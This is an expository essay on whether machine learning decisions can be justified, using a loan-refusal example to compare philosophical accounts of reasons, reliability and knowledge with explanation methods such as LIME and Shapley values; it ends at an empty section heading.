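# Whether machine learning systems can justify their decisions

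## What distinguishes a justification from an explanation

Banks, hospitals and public agencies delegate some decisions to machine learning systems, programs that derive their rules from past examples instead of receiving them from a programmer. People affected by these decisions ask for reasons, and a field of research called explainable AI has developed to provide them. Whether its explanations also justify the decisions depends partly on how the systems work and partly on what philosophers and lawyers require of a reason.

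A bank might refuse a loan to an applicant whose income is low and whose debts are high. The bank uses a classifier, a program that sorts each case into one of a fixed set of categories (here "approve" and "refuse") using patterns extracted from earlier cases. If she asks why she was refused, the bank could give her three different answers. It could describe how the program multiplied her figures by weights and added the results to get a total that missed the threshold. It could tell her which figures mattered most, for instance that her debts affected the result more than her income did. Or it could argue that low income and high debt are good grounds for refusing a loan of this size, because people in that position often cannot repay and a default would hurt her as well as the bank.

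The first two answers are explanations. An explanation is an account of how or why a decision came about, and it can be complete and accurate even if the decision was terrible. Only the third answer offers a justification, which gives reasons why the decision is acceptable by some standard. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, gives the example of a report that an applicant's age of 55 contributed 40% towards a rejection. If the report is accurate, it explains the rejection, but it does not show that age is a proper ground for refusing credit. The applicant might well use it in court as evidence against the lender.

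Some definitions collected in the survey *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025) instead treat justification as a type of explanation, one that shows why a decision is good without necessarily describing the algorithm, but the underlying distinction is the same. Brandes (2026), in *Record Sufficiency*, draws it much as above, crediting earlier work by Tajouri and colleagues. Górski borrows an older version from the philosophy of science, which separates the context of discovery (how someone arrived at a conclusion) from the context of justification (what supports it). A judge's written opinion, for example, is not expected to describe the brain activity that led to the ruling. Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019), in *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, report the computer scientist Ed Felten's point that a person may understand how an algorithm works and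 still want to know how its workings fit with a legal or moral code.

The applicant may want more than an explanation or a justification. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) distinguishes factual explanations (which inputs and procedures influenced the outcome) from normative ones (why the standards are just), actionable ones (how to correct the outcome or have someone review it) and institutional ones (who approved the judgment and who supervises it). Giving one kind does not automatically provide another. For example, advice to pay off a credit card may be the most useful thing the bank could tell her, but it does not establish whether the refusal was right.

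### Reasons that favour and reasons that move

Justifications and explanations both give reasons, but the word "reason" has two senses. A normative reason is "a consideration that counts in favour of" acting in some way, a phrase that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* takes from T. M. Scanlon. A motivating reason is the consideration the person acted on. *Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) describes a man who suspects that he has a blood-borne disease and gives blood because he knows the transfusion service will test it. His motive explains what he did but does not justify it, since he could have gone to his doctor without putting anyone else at risk.

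A reason can also fail both to explain a decision and to justify it. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Explanation and justification in partial view AI models* reports an example that Babic gave at a 2022 panel. He imagined a court clerk who says a prisoner was refused parole because of the prisoner's orange shirt. Prisoners wear orange, so the account fits the facts of the case, but the shirt neither influenced the judge nor supports the ruling.

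A classifier has no motives in the ordinary sense, so the nearest thing it has to a motivating reason is whatever in the input actually produced the output. Scholars disagree about whether a justification must mention this. Babic and colleagues hold that it need not, because good normative reasons suffice. American administrative law leans toward requiring it. As Brandes recounts, a court reviews an agency's decision on the grounds the agency invoked when it acted, and is suspicious of reasons supplied afterwards. The philosophy of belief has more exact terms for this disagreement.

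### Having good reasons and deciding on them

In *On the Relationship between Propositional and Doxastic Justification*, Turri describes two jurors who have followed the same trial with equal care. Both have evidence that shows the defendant is guilty. Miss Knowit believes he is guilty because of that evidence, while Miss Not believes it because he looks suspicious. Both jurors have what philosophers call propositional justification, meaning that good reasons for the belief are available to them. Only Miss Knowit has doxastic justification, which requires that the belief be based on good reasons.

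The distinction carries over from beliefs to decisions. The applicant's file contains two facts that support a refusal, her income and her debts. Suppose the classifier gave almost no weight to either and refused her because of her postcode, which happened to correlate with default in the bank's old records. The refusal may still be the right result, but it was not based on the facts that support it. Her case alone would not reveal this, but it would become clear if the bank also refused a neighbour with a large salary and no debts, or if it approved her after she moved across town with her finances unchanged.

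The missing link is basing, the relation between a belief or decision and the reasons on which it rests. Accounts of basing differ, and the differences matter when a machine makes the decision. On the most common account, a belief rests on a reason if the reason causes the belief in an appropriate way. The words "in an appropriate way" are needed because a belief can be caused by something it does not rest on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* repeats an example from Alvin Plantinga, in which a man sees Sylvia, is so rattled that he spills his tea on his leg, and comes to believe that his leg hurts. Seeing Sylvia caused the belief but is no reason for it. A loan system could go wrong in a similar way. If an applicant has so many debts that listing them takes an extra page, and a faulty program refuses every application with an extra page, then her debts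 caused the refusal but were not the basis for it.

The encyclopedia describes a repair by Kevin McCain on which only direct causes count, and something is a cause if intervening on it, with the other causes held fixed, would change the belief. Bondy (2017), in *Epistemic basing relation*, also lists a dispositional account, on which a belief rests on a reason if the believer would revise or abandon the belief on losing the reason. Both tests are easier to run on a classifier than on a juror, because an engineer can raise the income figure, leave everything else alone and run the program again. The doxastic account is much harder for a program to satisfy, because on that view a belief rests on a reason only if the reason seems good to the believer, and it is doubtful that a credit-scoring program has any impressions at all. A fourth account appeals to what believers would say in defence of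 their beliefs if asked, and a program that writes fluent text might satisfy it too easily.

Keith Lehrer's much-debated case of a superstitious lawyer bears on whether a reason can justify a belief without explaining why someone holds it. The lawyer believes his client is innocent of a murder because the cards indicate it. He then finds a complicated line of reasoning that shows the client is innocent, and he recognises that it does. But he and everyone else badly want the killer to have been found, so the reasoning alone could not have convinced him, and only his faith in the cards sustains his belief. Lehrer thought the reasoning could still give the lawyer knowledge, which would mean that a belief can be based on a reason that does not cause it. Alvin Goldman was unconvinced, and held that the lawyer does not know if he believes only because of the cards. For lending, Goldman's verdict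 looks safer, because an applicant has a fair complaint against a bank that can give an excellent argument about her income and debt but would have refused her because of her postcode whatever the figures were.

Basing a belief on good reasons may not be enough to justify it. Turri describes a juror who knows that the defendant had a motive, had threatened the victim, was at the scene and left fingerprints on the weapon. She concludes that he is guilty because, according to her reading of tea leaves, these facts make guilt likely. Turri also describes a man who reasons from two relevant premises, but by a rule that allows any conclusion to follow from any two premises. Both people base their beliefs on good evidence but use it badly. A lending program would do the same if it consulted the right two figures but combined them by a rule that would refuse any applicant.

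Turri concludes that philosophers have the order of explanation backwards. He proposes that a person has propositional justification for a belief because she possesses some competent way of arriving at it. If he is right, a classifier needs more than the two facts in the file to have good reasons. It also needs a sound way of using them. A program that cannot connect debt with repayment lacks one, although a loan officer reading the same file may have it.

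### The refusal set out as an argument

The philosopher Stephen Toulmin proposed a layout for arguments that has six parts in Brandes's summary. The first two are a claim and the data offered for it. A warrant permits the step from data to claim, and backing supports the warrant. A qualifier limits the claim's strength or scope, and a rebuttal states the conditions under which the claim would fail. The table sets out the refusal in these six parts and shows what the bank's second answer, a list of influential inputs, contributes to each.

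| Part | In the loan case | What a list of influential inputs contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The bank should refuse this loan | Only the fact that the program's output was "refuse" |
| Data | Her income is low and her debts are high | These facts, if the list matches what the program used |
| Warrant | People whose debts are high relative to their income should not receive a further loan of this size | Nothing |
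| Backing | Repayment records, and lending rules that make income and expenses relevant | Nothing |
| Qualifier | "Probably", or "on present figures" | Nothing, though the score itself may express a probability |
| Rebuttal | Unless a guarantor steps in, or the debt figure is wrong | Nothing |

The list does supply the data for a justification, but bad data could be listed in the same form, as "age 55, 40%" and "debt, 40%" show. The two entries differ in their warrant and its backing. In the European Union, part of that backing is statutory, because the consumer credit directive that Górski discusses requires lenders to assess creditworthiness on relevant and accurate information about income, expenses and other economic circumstances. A weight cannot replace a warrant, since it measures how much an input changed the score, not how much the input should influence a lender.

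Other explanation formats come closer to justification but still fall short. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) considers "anchors", the smallest sets of input values that suffice for a given output. An anchor for our applicant might read "income below this, debt above that, therefore refuse", which looks much like a warrant. But it is a rule the program follows, and following a rule does not defend it. The paper also gives an example of what defending a rule involves. Many people think a very high salary is enough for approval, but heavy debt or an unstable job history may outweigh it, and someone who holds the salary rule has to answer that challenge.

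A counterfactual explanation identifies a change in an applicant's data that would have reversed the decision. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, give the standard example of a loan that the bank would have approved if the applicant's income had been $5,000 higher. This explanation shows where the threshold is but gives no reason for putting it there.

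Górski would require the bank to supply the missing parts: the facts of the case, the legal and contractual provisions that apply, and a chain of argument connecting them. European data protection guidance, which he cites, similarly calls for the categories of data used and the reason they are pertinent, which Toulmin would call a warrant.

Some machines can now produce prose of this kind. A language model generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, and it may write intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before its answer. Asked about the loan, a language model can write something for all six slots, including backing and rebuttal. This answers the objection that the list leaves them empty, but not the objection from basing, because a well-formed argument may have had no more to do with the refusal than the lawyer's complicated reasoning had to do with his belief.

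### Access to reasons, and three views of knowledge

Philosophers also disagree about whether a person must have access to what justifies their belief. Internalists say they must, typically through reflection. Externalists say that facts the believer cannot access can justify a belief. On reliabilism, the best-known version of externalism, a belief's justification depends on whether the process that produced it usually produces true beliefs. Ordinary cases challenge demanding forms of internalism. The encyclopedia's entry observes that most people cannot remember how they learned that tigers are native to Asia, yet seem justified in believing it. Turri notes that young children have good reasons for many beliefs but lack the concept of evidence. An externalist can therefore allow that a classifier with no access to its own workings may still produce justified output, while an internalist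 would require that some person or system have access to the reasons.

Three further demands come from research on how people's views of knowledge mature. *A critical review of pre-post surveys designed to measure student epistemology* (Chatzikyriakidou, Hall and colleagues, 2025) describes stage theories in which novices tend to think of knowledge as true or false, something one has or lacks, while experts regard it as constructed, dependent on context and open to change as information arrives. The review treats these features together, but the loan case shows how they differ. Tentative knowledge is held as open to revision when new evidence arrives, such as proof that the applicant has cleared her debts. The support for contextual knowledge depends on the situation in which someone applies it, so a debt ratio may be informative for a salaried clerk but misleading for a farmer paid once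 a year. Constructed knowledge is knowledge that the knower builds and tests instead of receiving it ready-made. The research concerns students' beliefs about what they learn, and it does not establish that a decision lacking any of these features is unjustified. Each feature needs its own argument before it can serve as a requirement on machines.

### What the justification is for

"Is it justified?" can refer to the bank's use of the classifier at all, to this particular output, or to the action the bank took on it. Huang and Grote apply "justification" only to the use of the model as a whole, across everyone it may affect. They divide it into epistemic justification, which concerns reliability, and moral justification, which concerns matters such as fairness and legitimacy. They note that Dishaw disagrees, holding that the justification of an algorithmic decision must convey the reasons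 for that particular decision. The applicant has reason to side with Dishaw, because the classifier may be wrong about her even if it rarely errs and the bank was right to adopt it.

A sound output also does not settle what to do with it. Babic and colleagues discuss a system that predicts when patients will die, loosely modelled on one built by Stanford researchers. Even if its forecast is accurate, doctors must still decide whether telling a patient would better serve her dignity and autonomy. In lending, one organisation may produce the output and another may act on it. The Court of Justice of the European Union considered such an arrangement in the SCHUFA case, named after a German credit agency, and held that the data protection rules on automated decisions can apply when a lender draws strongly on a score from an outside agency. Górski compares the lender to a judge who has called an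 expert witness. The judge may follow the expert almost every time, but she cannot justify her ruling solely by saying that the expert decided the matter.

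## Whether a reliable track record justifies a decision

The bank could defend its refusal by pointing out that the classifier has been right in nearly every case anyone has checked, and claiming that this record entitles the bank to believe its verdict on the applicant. This defence is reliabilist because it appeals to how often the process succeeds. The bank can use it without discussing the applicant's income or debts, and without anyone examining how the program works.

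Smart and colleagues (2020), in *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough*, argue that people who adopt machine learning already treat a reliable track record as justification, usually without saying so. They borrow a case from the philosopher Richard Feldman, in which a novice and an expert birdwatcher see a pink-spotted flycatcher land on a branch. Both correctly believe that it is one, but the novice is guessing. The expert matches the bird against a large store of remembered ones, a process that usually gives the right answer, so only her belief is justified. She could not describe the process in detail and, if pressed, might say only that she is an expert. Smart and colleagues think a classifier trained on millions of bird photographs can justify a belief in the same way.

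A reliable process can still go wrong, especially in unfamiliar surroundings. Dragonflies find water by the polarised light it reflects, but oil polarises light more strongly, so they sometimes land in pools of oil and get stuck. Smart and colleagues accept that machine learning models can fail in a similar way. They would restrict claims of reliability to cases like those in the training data and have users keep checking that a model still fits the population it is used for. They also deny that reliability can morally justify a decision, which they think requires human procedures for challenge and accountability.

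### What makes a program reliable

*Grounds for trust* (Durán and Formanek 2018) develops computational reliabilism, a version of the theory for computer simulations. On this view, a person's belief about a result is justified if it comes from a reliable computational process. The paper names four sources of evidence for reliability: verification and validation (checking that the program does what its designers specified, and that its results match the world), robustness analysis, a history of successful and unsuccessful implementations, and expert knowledge. *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* (Schmidt and Blatt 2026) observes that computational reliabilism is a hybrid, because pure reliabilism does not require anyone to know that the process is reliable, whereas Durán and Formanek expect users to have reasons for thinking it is.

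*Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) extends the theory to machine learning and groups the indicators of reliability into three types: technical performance, connection with scientific knowledge of the subject, and acceptance by scientific and other communities after testing and debate. Durán defines reliability as a propensity to give true outputs over an appropriate range of cases. A good record does not guarantee this propensity, since a lending program might have an excellent record only because the bank gave it easy applications.

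Durán adds that a program may be reliable in one place but not in another. IBM's Watson for Oncology, a system that recommended cancer treatments, had some success in the United States, although critics thought IBM had exaggerated this success. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its outputs matched or came close to the local doctors' best diagnoses.

### Accurate for whom?

Suppose the bank tests its classifier on 1,000 applicants. It correctly classifies 882 of the 900 people in one group (98%) and 68 of the 100 people in another (68%). That is 950 of the 1,000 overall, so the bank can truthfully advertise 95% accuracy. But if our applicant belongs to the smaller group, the error rate for people like her is 32%, not the 5% suggested by the advertised accuracy.

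Even the figure for her group could mislead her. Suppose the program refused 50 of those 100 people, and all 32 of its mistakes were refusals of people who would have repaid. Then only 18 of the 50 refusals, or 36%, were right. This figure seems the most relevant to her because she was refused, but the other two describe the program just as accurately.

The classifier's success rate depends on which class of cases one counts, a difficulty known as the reference class problem. Epistemologists discuss a related difficulty, the generality problem, which arises because the process behind any belief can be described in many ways. The bank's process could be described as "using this classifier" or as "using this classifier on self-employed applicants with high debts", and each description may have a different success rate. Narrower classes seem more relevant to the applicant, but they contain fewer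 cases, and a class that matches her in every respect contains only her. Deciding which similarities matter takes some understanding of why people fail to repay, which the reliabilist defence seemed to make unnecessary.

Overall accuracy is even less informative when the outcome is rare. Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, points out that if 2% of patients have a disease, a model that hardly ever detects it will be right about nearly everyone, even if its outputs have little to do with who is ill. A bank that uses a model for lending also cannot easily check its refusals, because an applicant who gets no loan has no chance to repay one. The bank's record is therefore weakest for the decisions that refused applicants would want to question.

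### Support from nearby cases

One response is to look for evidence about each case separately. Virani, Iyer and Yang (2020), in *Justification-Based Reliability in Machine Learning*, object to using average accuracy as the justification for an individual prediction, and they propose a method that accepts a prediction only if similar training examples support it. The method starts with a trained neural network, a program that passes its inputs through successive layers of simple calculations. It treats the network's prediction as a belief in need of support and then proceeds in four steps:

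1. It records the numbers that the new case produces in a few chosen layers of the network.
2. In each of these layers, it finds the training examples whose numbers lie within a fixed distance of the new case's, and collects their known labels.
3. It pools the labels from all the chosen layers. If any layer has no examples within range, it treats the whole pool as empty.
4. It compares the pool with the prediction. If the pool contains only the predicted label, the output is "I know". If the pool contains the predicted label and others, the output is "I may know". If the predicted label is missing, the output is "I don't know".

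For our applicant, the training examples would be earlier borrowers. If every borrower within range defaulted, a prediction of default would get "I know". It would get "I may know" if some defaulted and others repaid, and "I don't know" if nobody was within range or everyone within range repaid.

The answers depend heavily on the choice of distance. At a distance near zero, no case has neighbours and the answer is always "I don't know", while at a very large distance, every case has neighbours of every kind and the answer is always "I may know". Virani and colleagues choose the distance that gives the most "I know" answers on a separate set of examples.

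On images of handwritten digits, the network was right 96% of the time. The fixed-distance method labelled 59% of ordinary test images "I know", and the network classified 99.7% of those correctly, compared with 90.7% of the rest. The researchers then altered the images to fool the network. A rival method, which accepted an answer when the network's confidence score was high, still accepted 85% of the altered images, and the network classified fewer than 3% of those correctly. The neighbour method accepted almost none of the altered images.

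It did less well on data about electricity grid stability, which, like a loan file, consist of a short list of figures. There, "I know" was right 99% of the time on clean inputs but only 86% and 74% of the time under two kinds of added noise. Virani and colleagues also acknowledge that mathematical closeness may not match real similarity, particularly in the early layers. Lending might be difficult too, because people with similar finances often have different outcomes, and a single borrower who repaid is enough to turn "I know" into "I may know".

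The neighbours provide inductive evidence that this particular prediction is true. This evidence addresses the applicant's complaint better than an average over everyone does, but it is still evidence of reliability, and it does not explain why the resemblance should count against her. The network computes its prediction without using the neighbours, so the decision to accept the prediction rests on them, but the refusal itself does not. If the training labels record a previous loan officer's prejudices instead of actual repayments, the neighbours will support a prejudiced refusal just as strongly.

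### Right by luck

A belief can be justified and true and still fall short of knowledge. Philosophers call examples of this Gettier cases, after Edmund Gettier, who published two of them in 1963. In a standard example that Vandenburgh repeats, someone looks at a clock that reads 8:14 and concludes that it is 8:14. Clocks are generally reliable, but this one has stopped. Her belief is true only by luck, so she does not know what time it is.

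Vandenburgh thinks some accurate classifiers leave their users in a similar position. He discusses DeGrave and colleagues' study of a model that detected Covid-19 from chest X-rays. The model's positive and negative training images came from different collections, which differed in how much space appeared above the patients' shoulders. The model relied partly on that space, so it might diagnose a patient correctly because of how she was positioned.

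The luck here lies in the process itself, whereas the clock-watcher's ordinary method fails only because her environment is unlucky. Vandenburgh therefore finds a closer parallel in a hypothetical case where a court blames a company for a bus crash solely because it runs 80% of the city's buses. Courts that followed this policy would usually be right, but the company's share of the buses has no direct connection with who caused this crash.

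He calls the missing condition safety. A belief is safe if it could not easily have been wrong, meaning that it is true in all similar situations in which the person would still hold it. DeGrave and colleagues in effect tested this by combining images of healthy lungs with backgrounds from Covid patients, and the model performed worse. Comparing the applicant with a well-paid, debt-free neighbour tests safety in the same way. If the program would refuse them both, its prediction about the applicant was unsafe, even if she would have defaulted.

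A program can be safe without ignoring every irrelevant input. Vandenburgh gives the example of a model that must report whether *x* is 0 or 1 and also receives an irrelevant number *y*, which is also 0 or 1. It calculates *z* = *x* + 0.3*xy* and answers 1 if *z* is greater than 0.5. Since *z* is 0 when *x* is 0, and either 1 or 1.3 when *x* is 1, *y* sometimes changes *z* but never the answer. Similarly, a postcode could affect a credit score without ever changing the decision, although using it might still break a rule against considering postcodes.

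A model's safety also depends on its setting. A Covid detector that mistakes SARS for Covid may be safe in a hospital that never has SARS patients. In a hospital with many of them, even its correct diagnoses of Covid are unsafe, because the patient could easily have been someone with SARS. Vandenburgh requires a model to withstand only the changes and attacks that are likely where people use it.

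None of this refutes reliabilism about justification, since the woman looking at the stopped clock is justified. Vandenburgh's conclusion also requires the premise that people should believe something, act on it and stop investigating only when they know it. That is a demanding standard for lending, where nobody knows who will repay and banks have to act on probabilities. A weaker standard still seems reasonable, that a refusal should not depend on a feature that someone well able to repay could easily have had.

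### High scores with missing conditions

Researchers can check whether an accurate program has learned the right grounds if they write the rules themselves. Bench-Capon (1993), in *Neural Networks and Open Texture*, invented a welfare benefit for pensioners visiting a spouse in hospital. Claimants had to meet six conditions:

- They had reached pension age, which was 60 for women and 65 for men.
- They had paid contributions in at least four of the last five relevant years.
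- They were married to the patient.
- They were not absent from the United Kingdom.
- They had no more than £3,000 in capital.
- They lived within 50 miles of the hospital if the patient was an in-patient, or beyond 50 miles if the patient was an out-patient.

Bench-Capon trained three small neural networks on 2,400 artificial cases, half of them eligible. Each case contained 12 relevant facts and 52 irrelevant ones. On 2,000 new cases, the networks with one, two and three hidden layers (layers between input and output) were right 99.25%, 98.90% and 98.75% of the time.

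He then varied the claimant's age while keeping the other five conditions satisfied. The networks with one and two hidden layers approved claimants of almost any age. The network with three responded to age and sex, but it set the pension ages much too low and put them 15 years apart instead of five. All three ignored the distance condition. A 70-year-old who met every condition could therefore get the right answer from a network that would also have approved her at 30.

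The scores were high because most ineligible claimants failed several conditions at once. Bench-Capon had designed each of the 1,200 ineligible cases to fail one condition, but filled in the other facts at random. A network that checked only four conditions would catch the 800 cases designed to fail one of those four. He estimated roughly that it would also catch all but 25 of the other 400, because each of the four checks would catch half of the cases that remained. The network would decide 2,375 of the 2,400 cases correctly, or 99%, while ignoring a third of the conditions. When he tested the networks on ineligible claimants who each failed just one condition, their accuracy fell to between 72% and 77%.

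In *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions*, Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2021) repeated the experiment with modern software and added separate tests for the age and distance conditions. In each of these tests, the claimants met all the other conditions, so the network could do well only if it had learned the condition being tested. They also tried much larger training sets. The table gives average accuracies over 50 runs for the networks with one hidden layer. "Near misses" are ineligible claimants who fail exactly one condition.

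| Training cases | Ordinary test | Near-miss test | Age and sex test | Distance test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 ordinary | 98.97% | 72.39% | 52.14% | 50.05% |
| 2,400 with near misses | 96.13% | 90.51% | 86.40% | 85.77% |
| 50,000 ordinary | 99.80% | 80.98% | 60.22% | 64.44% |
| 50,000 with near misses | 99.64% | 98.53% | 98.51% | 97.17% |

A network that approved everyone would score 50% on the distance test, so the network in the first row had learned essentially nothing about distance. Yet anyone choosing between the first two networks by their scores on ordinary cases would have picked the first. Training on 2,400 cases with near misses also taught the two conditions far better than training on 50,000 ordinary cases.

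Steging and colleagues found the same pattern in a real body of law, the Dutch rules on when someone must repair damage they have caused. Their version of the rules has ten yes-or-no facts, which give 1,024 possible cases. Networks trained on 500 examples, covering about a third of those cases, still scored 98% to 99% on a general test. But under the law, a person has this duty only if the act is imputable to them, meaning roughly that they can be held responsible for it. When this condition was not met, the networks with three hidden layers wrongly predicted a duty 87.5% of the time.

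The experiments establish that a network can score 99% while ignoring a legal requirement. They used small networks and artificial cases, so they do not indicate how often working systems have the same fault. They also do not show that networks cannot learn such requirements. When Steging and colleagues reduced the welfare rules to the age and distance conditions and removed the irrelevant facts, the networks learned both conditions almost perfectly.

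### How a reliabilist can reply

A reliabilist can answer that the faulty networks were never reliable. Durán's definition refers to an appropriate range of cases, and near misses surely belong in that range. Bench-Capon suspected that many real claims would be near misses, because people with no chance of a benefit seldom apply for it. On this view, the missing conditions matter because they cause errors, and sufficiently varied testing will expose those errors. Vandenburgh attributes a similar position to Mishra, that a model's use of odd features is a problem only if it makes the model unreliable in practice.

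The reply is sound, but it depends on someone knowing which cases to test. Bench-Capon found the gaps only because he had written the conditions, and he stresses that without such knowledge nobody could have told that there were more than four. Steging and colleagues recommend measuring accuracy, having experts design tests for particular conditions, and then seeing how the system performs on them, which requires the same kind of knowledge. A lender would need to know what makes a refusal proper before it could find out whether its program was reliable in the relevant sense.

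Durán goes further in discussing a network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang built in 2016 to separate criminals from non-criminals by their faces. They used about 1,850 identity photographs and reported a score that Durán treats as roughly 95% accuracy. When they retrained the network on randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which suggested that it had not simply memorised the photographs. Durán still considers the network unreliable because it has no connection with what is known about crime, a socially defined category that involves law, psychology and economic conditions.

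That verdict is attractive, but his definition may not support it. If reliability means only a tendency to produce true outputs, then a face classifier that was right 95% of the time everywhere would be reliable, however absurd its grounds. Durán could say that the missing connection with science is evidence that the accuracy would not last, and he does doubt that it would hold up on larger and more varied data. Or he could require the connection in its own right. That would exclude the absurd classifier, but only by asking whether its grounds make sense, a question reliabilism was supposed to avoid.

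### Trust in the output and reasons for the refusal

Durán and Formanek's definition is about the beliefs of a program's users, and Schmidt and Blatt argue that reliability must therefore belong to the user and the program together. They imagine a robot that reports "door, 100%". An inexperienced operator may conclude that the object is certainly a door, while someone who knows the system's limits will be more careful, so the same output can contribute to a reliable process in one person and an unreliable one in another. They also argue that higher moral stakes require a higher success rate, and that most users need independent certifiers because they cannot assess a system themselves.

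Reliability chiefly justifies a user's trust. It justifies the output only indirectly, because a suitably informed person would be justified in believing it. That person would be justified in believing a prediction, for example that a loan applicant would probably default. A record of accurate predictions cannot establish how likely a default must be before the bank should refuse the loan, or whether the bank may use the applicant's postcode to estimate her risk of default.

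Trust based on a track record is also provisional. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) describes reliability as providing defeasible reasons, which further information can defeat, for using an output in action and further deliberation. A loan officer who has read the file and thinks the applicant would repay has to decide how much weight to give the program if it disagrees. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) considers the same conflict between doctors and medical models. One proposal is to defer to whichever is more reliable, but the paper concludes that computational reliabilism cannot yet settle such disagreements, partly because most experts stop short of declaring the models superior to human specialists. Even if that comparison were settled, a loan officer whose program is wrong about 5% of applicants would still have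 to work out whether this applicant is one of them, and for that he would want to compare the program's grounds with his own.

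## How explanations are made after the decision

A loan officer who wants to compare the program's reasons with his own usually cannot find them by inspecting the program, because a neural network spreads its calculation over thousands or even millions of numbers. He can instead use a post-hoc explanation, which a separate procedure produces after the decision. Three widely used procedures are LIME, Shapley-value attribution and counterfactual explanation. All can work without access to the program's internals, by running it on altered versions of the applicant's file and recording how the output changes.

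Suppose the bank's program uses only income and debt. It gives each applicant a refusal score between 0 and 1, and the bank refuses anyone who scores 0.45 or more. Someone with a comfortable income and small debts scores 0.2. A low income alone raises the score to 0.3, and high debt alone raises it to 0.4. Our applicant has both problems and scores 0.9, much higher than the 0.5 she would get if the two separate increases were added together.

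### Fitting a simple model near the case

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". It relies on the fact that a complicated program may behave simply in the neighbourhood of a single case, much as a short enough stretch of a curve looks straight. The procedure has five steps:

1. It describes the case, *x*, as a list of features that can be on or off. For our applicant, "low income" and "high debt" are both on.
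2. It makes altered copies of the case by switching features off at random, and runs the program on each copy, *z*, to get a score, f(z).
3. It gives each copy a weight according to its closeness to the original, π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²), where D is a measure of distance and σ is a width that the user chooses.
4. It fits a simple model, g, usually a weighted sum of a few features, by minimising Σ π(z) [f(z) − g(z)]² + Ω(g). The first term measures how badly the simple model matches the program, with nearby copies counting most. The second penalises complexity, for instance by ruling out models with more than a set number of features.
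5. It reports the weights in the simple model as the explanation.

The loan case has only four combinations of features. Suppose LIME tries each combination once, and gives a weight of 1 to the applicant's own case, 0.5 to each copy with one feature switched off and 0.25 to the copy with both switched off. The best-fitting simple model is then roughly

score = 0.02 + 0.37 × (low income) + 0.47 × (high debt).

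The bank could tell her that her debts counted somewhat more than her income. The model reproduces her score fairly well (0.86 instead of 0.9), but it gives someone with neither problem a score of 0.02, while the program gives 0.2.

The two weights also depend on the chosen width. They are 0.3 and 0.4 if all four copies count equally, and approach 0.5 and 0.6 if almost only the closest copies count. Nothing in the program determines which pair the applicant should be given. With more features, LIME can try only a sample of the possible copies, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identifies this sampling as another source of uncertainty. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if a program behaves irregularly even close to the case, there may be no weighted sum that describes it faithfully, though LIME can estimate how poor the fit is.

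LIME has nevertheless exposed serious faults. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a program that sorted online posts by whether they were about Christianity or atheism, with 94% accuracy on posts held back from training. The explanation for one post gave weight to words from message headers, such as "Posting" and "Host", revealing a dependence that the program's accuracy had hidden. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism.

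### Dividing the score among the inputs

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint cost or gain among the people who produced it. Babic and colleagues give the example of Alice and Bob, who share a taxi. If Alice orders it, the fare is $10 and adding Bob costs another $10. If Bob orders it, the fare is $15 and adding Alice costs another $5. The total is $20 either way. Each person's share is the average of what they add to the fare in the two cases, so Alice pays $7.50 and Bob pays $12.50.

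Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applied this idea to predictions under the name SHAP. The inputs take the place of the passengers, and the difference between the applicant's score and a baseline takes the place of the fare. The value for input *i* is

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ f(S and i) − f(S) ],

where M is the number of inputs, S is a set of inputs that does not include *i*, and f(S) is the score when only the inputs in S are present. The sum runs over every such set. The factorials give the proportion of all possible orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before *i*.

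In the loan example, income and debt can be added in two orders. If income comes first, it raises the score from 0.2 to 0.3, and debt then raises it to 0.9. If debt comes first, it raises the score from 0.2 to 0.4, and income then raises it to 0.9. Income therefore adds 0.3 on average (0.1 and 0.5), and debt adds 0.4 (0.6 and 0.2). The two averages add up to 0.7, the difference between the applicant's score of 0.9 and the baseline of 0.2.

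Lundberg and Lee proved that, among explanations that give each input a number and add the numbers up, only Shapley values satisfy three conditions. The numbers must add up to the program's output, an absent input must receive zero, and an input's number must not fall if the program changes so that the input contributes at least as much as before in every combination of inputs. They also showed that LIME produces Shapley values if it weights its altered copies by a particular formula.

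Most programs cannot run with an input missing, so SHAP averages over other values the input might have had, often assuming for simplicity that the inputs are independent of one another. The applicant's attribution therefore depends partly on other people's files. The proof shows that only this division meets the three conditions, but a fair division of the score may not be what a refused applicant needs to know.

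### Two programs with the same attribution

A second bank might use a different program, B, which also gives the applicant 0.9. The table compares B with the first bank's program, A.

| | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Score with neither problem | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Score with low income only | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Score with high debt only | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Score with both | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Shapley value of low income | 0.3 | 0.3 |
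| Shapley value of high debt | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Decision if she clears her debt | Approve (0.3) | Refuse (0.5) |
| Decision if her income becomes comfortable | Approve (0.4) | Refuse (0.6) |

Program A adds little for a low income or high debt alone, but a lot for the two together. Program B adds 0.3 for a low income and 0.4 for high debt, regardless of what else is in the file. An applicant who is refused and receives the attribution "income 0.3, debt 0.4" cannot tell which program was used, or whether clearing her debt would get her the loan.

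The two banks would also have to defend different rules. The first refuses people who have both a low income and high debt, while the second refuses people who have either. An argument that supports the first rule might not support the second, since plenty of people with low incomes and no debts repay small loans. The attribution does not show which rule needs a defence or why debt should count at all.

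### The smallest change that reverses the decision

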